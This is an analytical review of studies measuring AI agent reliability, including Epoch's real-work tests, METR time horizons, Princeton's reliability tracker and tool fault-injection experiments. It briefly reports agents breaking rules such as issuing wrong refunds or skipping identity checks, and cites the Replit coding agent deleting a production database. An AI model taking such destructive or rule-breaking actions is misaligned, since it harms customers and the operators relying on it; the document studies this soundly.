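Because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test and now partly automates that step in its own work. This is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't measure how often the automation succeeds in regular use. Dropping a task that models can do also lowers the average score, which therefore understates how well models do across Epoch's work as a whole.

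*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

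Models with similar overall scores on an index can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company choosing between them for a coding agent by overall score would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

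The 17-point gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. On 11 equally weighted tasks, a model that scored 60 points lower on three and the same on the other eight would end up 16 points behind. Epoch's tasks are real work held to a real standard, but they all come from one research group, and another employer could see a different gap or none.

### Work that a client would pay for

Tests based on freelance jobs produce much lower scores. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes a benchmark that scores agents on whether a client would pay for the finished work. The best agent in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6 on the CoWork platform, scored 4.17%. Newer models have since replaced it, so the figure is most useful for showing how demanding the standard is.

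The freelance marketplace Upwork tested AI agents on 322 jobs that paying clients had posted and human freelancers had completed. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and an agent that misses a critical one fails the whole job, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*.

An all-or-nothing rule like this can turn a decent average score into a very low success rate. Suppose each job has eight critical criteria and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently. It will meet all eight in about 3% of jobs (0.65^8), so the same work could score 65% under Epoch's rubric and 3% under a client's rule. Real criteria are rarely independent, and an agent that does well on one will often do well on the rest, which raises the second figure. The freelance tests use realistic standards for finished work, but nobody's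 business depended on what the agents delivered.

### Time horizons and the 50% threshold

METR's time horizon relates an agent's success to the length of a task instead of to a list of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. A 27-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, not to how long the agent works.

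Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. People first complete the tasks to establish how long each one takes, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

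*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

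A business that needs 99% success wants a different point on the same curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which success equals p:

t_p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

If h is 27 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, 5.4 hours, the same curve puts the 99% horizon at about eight minutes. This is an extrapolation, and it is hard to check against the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Even if an agent completed all 31, its true failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 9%. Faulty tasks are another limit, because an agent can't score 99% on a test that wrongly fails it on 2% of tasks.

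The trend may be more informative than the level. If β stays the same, every doubling of the 50% horizon also doubles the 99% horizon. Getting from eight minutes to 27 hours would take nearly eight more doublings, or a little over two years at the current pace. But β may change, and the figures come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where success depends on judgment. For instance, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

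### How much a ranking is worth

METR defends benchmarks as a way to compare models, and its maintainer study gives some support, since newer models generally did better with both the tests and the maintainers. But maintainers were stricter than the tests by different amounts for different models, so a buyer can't correct the scores by subtracting the same number of points from each. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests almost equally often, with 61 and 63 patches, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

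Epoch's 17-point gap between level models looks like stronger evidence against benchmark rankings than it is. Suppose that the correlation between benchmark scores and real-work scores is r, and that real-work scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. For two models with the same benchmark score, the difference in real-work scores then has a standard deviation of

15 × √(2(1 − r²))

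With r = 0.8, the standard deviation is 12.7 points, and if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 18% of such pairs will be at least 17 points apart. So a benchmark can predict well across models in general and still produce one pair like Epoch's. With r = 0.95, only about 1% of pairs would be that far apart.

A benchmark's correlation with real work also depends on the range of models compared. It can be high across models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, because the differences are so large that almost any sensible test would detect them. Among the three or four models a company would consider buying, the benchmark scores are close together and the correlation can be much lower. A leaderboard is good enough for drawing up that shortlist, but to choose from it, the company needs a test with its own tasks, harness and standard of acceptable work.

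## Experiments with repeated runs and reworded requests

An audit can show that real work is harder than a benchmark, but often not why, because the tasks, graders and standard may all change at once. A controlled experiment changes one condition and keeps the task and its correct answer the same. Suppose a refund agent accepts "my desk lamp arrived cracked" but rejects "lamp came broken, refund pls". Either the wording or chance caused the difference, and repeated runs with the original wording show how often the agent's decision varies by chance.

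### Fifteen models under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Six were from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), and five from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4, 3.5 Haiku and 3 Haiku).

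The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short, checkable answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The team used only the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the label audit. Each agent was to attempt every task five times with nothing changed. It was then tested with five rewordings of each request, altered data formats and injected tool faults. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

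The team borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing changes? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resource use |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, data formats and interfaces, reworded requests |
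| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is it? | Compliance, harm severity |

### Consistency

If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

If an agent succeeds at a task in four of five runs, its consistency score for that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome is the same every time. One run that differs from the other four therefore lowers the score by almost two-thirds.

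If each task's true success probability replaces p̂, multiplying out the square shows that outcome consistency equals 1 − 4(pass@1 − pass^2). An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on the rest has the same average success rate but scores 0.68. Agents look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average.

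An error in the first version of the study made its outcome consistency scores much lower. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75. After the correction and the addition of newer models, the range is 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

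Two other metrics compare the paths that an agent takes in each pair of runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose a refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, but on the next run reads the policy before looking up the order. The first metric is 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second is 0.33 because matching the sequences takes two edits and each has three actions. Across models, the mix of actions was more stable than their order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for mix and 0.82 for order on τ-bench, and 0.71 and 0.53 on GAIA.

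The fourth metric measures how consistent the agent's cost, time and number of calls are. It is e raised to the power of minus v, where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which means the standard deviation of its resource use was, on average, about half the mean. A shop would find it hard to budget for an agent this variable, even if every refund were correct.

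Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but part of the pattern comes from the formula for outcome consistency. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², so an agent that fails almost every time gets a high score. The least accurate model on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly.

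Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids this problem. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro were within two points of each other in accuracy, but Flash had an outcome consistency of 0.86, against 0.79 for Pro. However, that difference in consistency amounts to only about two of the 26 tasks.

Temperature settings also complicate comparisons between generations of models. Temperature controls randomness in a model's choice of words, and the team set it to zero wherever possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load, so agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest. Reasoning models ran at their default temperature because users can't change it. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so progress in consistency may look slower than it was.

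### Reworded requests and altered formats

Prompt robustness is accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations, missing words and asides. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept this style for the rest of the conversation.

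This metric separated the models more clearly than the other robustness tests. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, which would lower its accuracy from 46.7% to about 32%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think small errors matter more on GAIA because a slight misreading can lead to a completely different web search, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few sensible tools to choose from.

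Some of these losses may not be the agent's fault. In one sample rewording, a passenger's "3 checked bags" became three bags "with me", so the agent could no longer tell that they were checked. That example used a different style setting from the main results, but GPT-4o wrote the rewordings for both. The automatic filter removed only formatting leftovers and very short rewordings, so it wouldn't have caught a change in meaning. The cap at 1 also biases the metric slightly downward, because good luck on the reworded tasks can't raise the score above 1 to offset bad luck.

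To test altered formats, the team renamed fields, changed date and time styles (for example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM") and wrapped tool responses in an extra layer. Most models lost little accuracy, and every GAIA score was at least 0.91. The team warns that these changes are mild compared with a new version of a tool or a reorganized database. Tool faults also had little effect on most models, but the harness retried failed calls automatically. At the nominal 20% fault rate, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent.

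### Calibration and discrimination

A shop could use an agent's confidence to decide which refunds staff should check. Calibration measures whether the stated percentages are right on average. The researchers group runs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines the two:

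Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score is the average error itself, where lower is better.)

Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time but differ in how useful their confidence ratings are. If the first always states 80% confidence, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.84 (on a scale where 1 is best), but staff can't use its ratings to decide which cases to check. Suppose the second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is only 0.90, because the answers it rates at 95% are always right and those it rates at 30% are always wrong, but its Brier score is 0.98 and staff can find every mistake by checking the low ratings.

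Recent models have improved more at calibration than at discrimination. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration on τ-bench rose from 0.77 to 0.83, while discrimination fell from 0.67 to 0.57. OpenAI's models did better, and GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 in both. Among newer models, discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or, for some of the most recent models, worsened.

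The Brier score hides some of this because it depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 79.5% of the time, and rates its chance of success at 79.5% every time, would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 had that success rate on τ-bench and scored 0.844, so its case-by-case ratings added very little. GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time and scored 0.695. It would have scored 0.761 by giving a 60.3% rating every time, so a shop would have lost nothing by using that average instead of GPT-5.2's ratings.

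### Two years of progress

The team averages consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. Its main finding is that this score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models, so it had no results for the newer GPT-6 and Claude Fable models. These figures come from its pages on Google's models, GPT-5.5, GAIA, and the airline results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

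| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench: GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
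| τ-bench: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| GAIA: GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GAIA: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The τ-bench figures seem to come from fewer runs than planned. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), and GPT-5.2's 60.3% also fits 78 runs. Neither percentage is possible with the planned 130 runs. With only 26 tasks, the standard error of an 80% score is 7 or 8 points, so the table isn't precise enough to rank the three newest models on τ-bench.

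The rise in reliability is also hard to compare with the rise in accuracy, because even weak agents have fairly high reliability scores and so have less room to improve. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points and reliability by only 0.04. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time and had a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable one succeeded 74.6% of the time and scored 0.87. The most reliable agent's failure rate was 70% lower than the least accurate agent's, and its distance from perfect reliability was 58% lower. Reliability still lags when measured this way, but by much less.

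Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability can be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In their essay on the earlier results, they calculate that if the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Safety isn't part of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous action. GPT-4o judged whether agents had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The results are too close to rank the newest models. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 5.1%, a difference of one run if each had 78.

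### Is reliability a separate problem from accuracy?

In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents still need separate reliability tests. They accept that perfect accuracy would make these tests unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are too far from it. The formula for outcome consistency supports them. At 60% accuracy, the lowest possible consistency is 0.04, so consistency can take almost any value. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy, and accuracy nearly determines consistency only at 99%, where the minimum is 0.96.

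They also expect agents to remain in this range because benchmarks keep getting harder. This argument is weaker for a business with a fixed job, such as handling refunds, which doesn't get harder when new benchmarks come out. An agent could become accurate enough at refunds that its inconsistency wouldn't matter much, even if it remains unreliable on GAIA. For high-stakes work without supervision, the researchers would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before considering reliability solved.

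More consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming assistant that gives everyone the same ideas isn't very useful, and an agent that tries different paths may cope better when one is blocked. The team replies that users can leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose, and suggests dropping the two path metrics in such cases. For the refund agent, I would keep outcome consistency as a target and treat the order of its lookups only as useful information for auditors.

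That flexibility makes the overall score harder to interpret, because the ranking can depend on the weights. By default, outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the total and the Brier score for a third, while calibration and discrimination have no separate weight. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.79 to 0.78. If consistency counted for half and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead, 0.77 to 0.74. The researchers say weighting the dimensions equally is only a default and advise users to look at the individual metrics. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked ones that favoured their conclusion.

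The most serious limitation is probably that each benchmark was run with only one harness. Claude Opus 4.5's first score of 42% on CORE-Bench came from the CORE-Agent harness. On Princeton's leaderboard, the same model scored 77.78% with the Claude Code harness but 33.33% with the HAL Generalist Agent, the harness that the reliability team used for GAIA. A change of harness that more than doubles accuracy could easily change consistency too. The team plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

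Harness defects can also directly distort reliability scores. While preparing the final version, researchers at Princeton University found that a missing software component made the GAIA agent fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. Because the agent failed these tasks every time, its results counted as perfectly consistent. The researchers also closed three leaks: a file containing the correct answers, file paths that revealed the benchmark's name, and websites with copies of the answers.

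These experiments don't test whether the metrics predict failures in production. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have warned of three known failures in advance, including the Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database. But they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not test the agents involved, so nobody knows whether those agents would have scored worse than agents that had no such failures.

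### Changing wording and tools together

The Princeton team changed one condition at a time. In production, a confusing message may arrive while a tool is failing, and an agent that can handle either problem alone might not handle both at once. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* varies the conditions together and reports a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that all k attempts succeed when the request has been reworded to degree ε and the tools fail at level λ.

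Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Each ran in the ReAct harness, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and in the Reflexion harness, which also has the agent review its failures before trying again. The 20 tasks were split evenly among scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models attempted every task twice with each harness, at each combination of three levels of wording and two levels of faults, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared types of fault.

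Light rewording used synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. A program then checked the final state, for example whether Bob had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight, regardless of which steps the agent took or how it phrased its answer.

With the original wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.88% of runs. Medium rewording lowered this to 88.12%, and Gupta reports 84.0% for medium rewording combined with faults. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.75% with rewording. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini, with no clear gain in reliability. When Gemini was tested under medium rewording, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% of runs and Reflexion in 86.3%. Gupta takes this as evidence that simpler designs are more robust, but the difference is only three runs out of 80.

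The size of the drop to 84.0% in the combined result is uncertain because the starting figure of 96.88% may be mislabeled. Gupta gives it as the result without faults, but that condition had only 80 runs per model, and 96.88% of 80 is 77.5, which is not a whole number of runs. The figure does match 155 of 160 runs, the total with and without faults.

To find out whether faults and rewording make each other worse, a tester would compare how much faults lower the success rate under the original wording and under the new wording. With 80 runs in each of the four conditions and success rates near 90%, the standard error of that comparison is about 7 points, even if every run is independent, so the experiment could have missed quite a large combined effect. Bringing the standard error below 2 points would take about 12 times as many runs, and they should cover many more than 20 tasks.

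Gupta suggests that an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark will succeed 70% to 80% of the time in production, and says that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%. The experiment doesn't support either estimate. Even the combined stress lowered Gemini's success by only about 13 points, and all 1,280 runs took place in simulated domains. A shop that wants to predict production success from test scores would have to compare its own test results with its agent's results with real customers.

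## Experiments that make tools fail on purpose

Rabanser and colleagues found that tool faults barely lowered the accuracy of most of their agents. Losses were severe in two other experiments. Average task scores fell by 60% when a program called MCP-Injector caused faults. On the ToolMaze benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of its tasks when the tools worked and about 6% when a tool returned wrong data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team broke the tools in a different way.

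### How a fault injector works

A fault injector sits between the agent and its tools. MCP-Injector, built by Iannillo and colleagues, handles each tool call in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments, such as a request to look up order 1182.
2. It decides whether to cause a fault, and which one, from a preset list with probabilities.
3. It either forwards the call to the real tool and alters the response, or returns an error without contacting the tool at all.
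4. It logs the fault, so that the tester can match it with what the agent did next.

The agent and the tools don't need any changes. The random choices come from a fixed seed, so they repeat exactly if the agent makes the same calls.

In production, a timeout can arrive after an action such as a refund has gone through, so an agent that retries pays the customer twice. MCP-Injector produces its errors without forwarding the call, so no refund is issued and a retry is harmless. To test for double refunds, a shop would need an injector that forwards the call and then hides the response.

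The injector itself might also disturb the agent. Iannillo and colleagues checked this by running every task with the injector in place but set to pass everything through unchanged. Agents completed 95% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model and harness, compared with 93% to 100% with no injector.

### Where the fault strikes

The same fault can have different effects at different points in a system. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added a one-second delay to a simple team of two agents, a planner and a coder. Delaying the planner's call to its language model lengthened the run by an average of 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds for delaying its message to the coder. In ChatDev, a larger team of software agents, the corresponding average increases were 48 and 59 seconds,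 but the medians were 14 and 7. A few very long runs evidently raised the averages, and some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents by deleting messages between them. On administrative tasks, teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy still succeeded 35% to 76% of the time after losing a tool's result, but never after losing the evidence meant for the agent that made the final check. Flat teams, where that agent could get the evidence another way, succeeded at least 94% of the time.

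Other tests break other parts of the system. AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the responses from the language model's API. WAREX adds network errors and website faults to existing tests of web-browsing agents. Gaia2 includes tasks in which simulated tools fail at random. MCP-Atlas connects agents to real tool servers, which can fail on their own. Those failures are realistic, but two models tested on different days may encounter different ones.

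### MCP-Injector: faults drawn from bug reports

In most fault tests, the researchers make up the mix of faults. Iannillo and colleagues instead based theirs on their collection of bug reports and code-change discussions, in which GPT-4o had classified 57,240 threads. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads as a check, and agreement was high. Most threads described no failure. The team used the rest to set the injector's fault probabilities, so permanent faults account for over 90% of the mix.

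Since people rarely report brief faults, this share could be far too high. If 90% of a service's failures were transient but users were 100 times more likely to report a permanent one, only about 8% of the reports would describe transient failures. Iannillo and colleagues recognize this bias and call their mix a stress profile. The mix also omits truncated responses and changes to a tool's format.

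The experiment used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the MCP-Bench benchmark's planner. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 25 tasks three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with the injector adding faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini graded the results from 0 to 10.

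Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a 60% drop. Most agents still finished and gave an answer, but the answers were much worse. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

The main reason is probably how the injector treated permanent faults. It drew a fault at the first tool call of a run, and if that fault was permanent, it applied to every later call to every tool. In the 65.6% of draws that were permanent errors, the agent had no working tool for the entire run and, however well it planned, could only answer from memory or report the problem.

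The grader gave higher scores for answering without tools than for reporting that a tool had failed. In one run, gpt-oss-120B said that its map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach, and it scored 0 on every measure. In another, it made no tool calls, converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The average of 3.23 therefore depends heavily on how much of a task an agent can do without tools. Scores fell by 19% on the unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that needed live data about games.

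In a selection of runs that the researchers read closely, gpt-oss-120B often reacted badly to permanent faults, treating them as temporary and retrying with slightly different arguments. On a car-pricing task, it noted that all three of its tools had denied access and considered stopping, but carried on. These examples all came from one model in one harness.

The faults that agents met also differed from the specified mix. Wrong but plausible output made up 12.5% of that mix but 28.9% of the faults that occurred. Agents kept calling tools that seemed to work, so they met an average of 7.5 faults in runs with wrong but plausible output, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent errors. Transient and intermittent faults together accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how agents handle a brief outage.

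No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, in 29 cases because the agent never called a tool. Without those 55 runs, the score falls by 67% instead of 60%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by recording whether each planned fault took effect.

LangChain lost the least, and the other two harnesses lost almost a point more. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because both intervals come close to zero and the MCP-Bench planner met far more faults per run than LangChain did (8.6 against 2.3). The planner usually responded to a failure by trying a different tool. Switching tools can't help when every tool is broken, but it may be the best response when only one is, so the harnesses could rank differently with a different mix of faults.

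### ToolMaze: tasks with a known way out

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed ToolMaze so that they would know how an agent could recover when a tool failed. They first built each task as a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow carries a call's result to a later call. A language model then wrote a customer's request to fit the graph. Starting from the graph allowed the researchers to list every valid path through a task. For example, an agent asked for a share price in euros might call one tool that returns the price in euros, or get the price in dollars and convert it.

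The experiment uses 400 tasks at four levels of complexity, and 270 simulated tools. Tasks at the first level have only one path. The second level has simple substitutes for a tool, the third has alternative chains of several tools, and the fourth combines these in longer tasks. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either loud or silent and either transient or permanent.

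When there are alternative tools, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck and always has another path. At the first level, an agent that meets a permanent fault has no other path, so it succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem.

ToolMaze's loud faults are errors such as "service unavailable" or "tool not found". For its silent faults, a language model wrote responses with the right format but wrong content, such as a negative price, weather for a different city, or a record updated before its creation date. The model's instructions required errors that common sense could detect. This excludes plausible but outdated data, such as yesterday's copy of an order record, so ToolMaze may understate how much damage silent faults can do.

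Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, and the table shows success rates for three. In the runs for the "warned" columns, they told the agent that tools might fail, instructed it to check whether results made sense, and allowed it to stop and report a step it couldn't complete.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
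|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – | 69.8% |
| Loud, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 68.0% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 34.8% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% | 12.0% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% | 9.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to loud, transient faults, which a retry would have fixed. The warning recovered nearly all of that loss, so the model was able to retry but often didn't do so unwarned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than two points to the same faults without the warning. All three models did badly on silent faults. The warning helped, but success remained far below its normal level.

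An agent warned to expect bad data might also reject good data. Zhu and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this because they used the warning only when a tool was going to fail. Testing for it would require running the warned agent on tasks with no faults.

Success rates under loud, permanent faults also differed greatly between levels, which the average doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55% of tasks with a simple substitute but only 6% of those with no alternative. The difference is partly due to the standard instructions, which told the agent to complete every part of the request and didn't mention that it could stop.

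Success rates depend on both how well an agent recovers from faults and how well it does the rest of the task. To isolate recovery, Zhu and colleagues measured the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent retried, switched or stopped appropriately, whether or not it finished the task. With the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of 81% of loud, transient faults and 28% of silent, transient ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for loud faults and 18% for silent ones.

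### Do larger models cope better?

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that fault tolerance improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than basic task success does. They plotted six open-weight models by total number of parameters and fitted a straight line to each measure. For every tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88, a ratio of 3.66.

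Both lines are fitted to only six models, which differ in more than size. The two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, make a cleaner comparison. Without faults, they succeeded on 41.5% and 42.0% of tasks respectively. With the standard instructions, both had an average recovery rate of about 30%. The difference in size between these two models had almost no effect on either measure, so the lines depend mostly on differences between model families.

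The ratio also compares percentage-point changes on two measures with different averages. Across the six models, success without faults averaged about 55%, and recovery with the standard instructions about 30%. Relative to those averages, success rose roughly twice as fast as recovery. Larger models may well improve less at recovery than at ordinary tasks, but this evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 3.66.

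Iannillo and colleagues' data are too imprecise to show whether the larger gpt-oss model tolerates faults better, although their paper's title ends with "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". They compared the share of its normal score that each model kept under faults and found a difference of −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The models kept only about 40% of their scores on average, so that interval leaves room for a large advantage for either one. The larger model finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap was there without faults.

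The experiment was also poorly suited to finding an advantage for the larger model. The two models had similar scores when the tools worked. A larger model might be better at noticing a wrong result or finding a substitute tool, but it could do neither when every tool returned an error on every call.

Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally improves with model size. But their measure isn't specific to tool faults, which hardly affected most of the models they tested.

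How a system is organized may matter more than which model it uses. When Zhou and colleagues changed the model in their multi-agent teams, they recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of the runs that had failed after a message fault. Switching to a flat team recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. They tested only three models, and lost messages are a different problem from broken tools. Still, a backup source of information can help any model, as long as the same fault doesn't affect both sources.

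To measure the effect of model size properly, researchers would need several models from one family, trained the same way, and faults that leave a way to finish the task. None of these studies has both.

### Why Princeton's agents scored near the ceiling

The Princeton injector selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. Of those faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network errors, so 90% were explicit failures that an agent could easily detect. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses, and an agent can probably notice some of those too.

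Before returning a fault to the agent, the injector gave the call up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. That is why only about 2% of calls returned a fault:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

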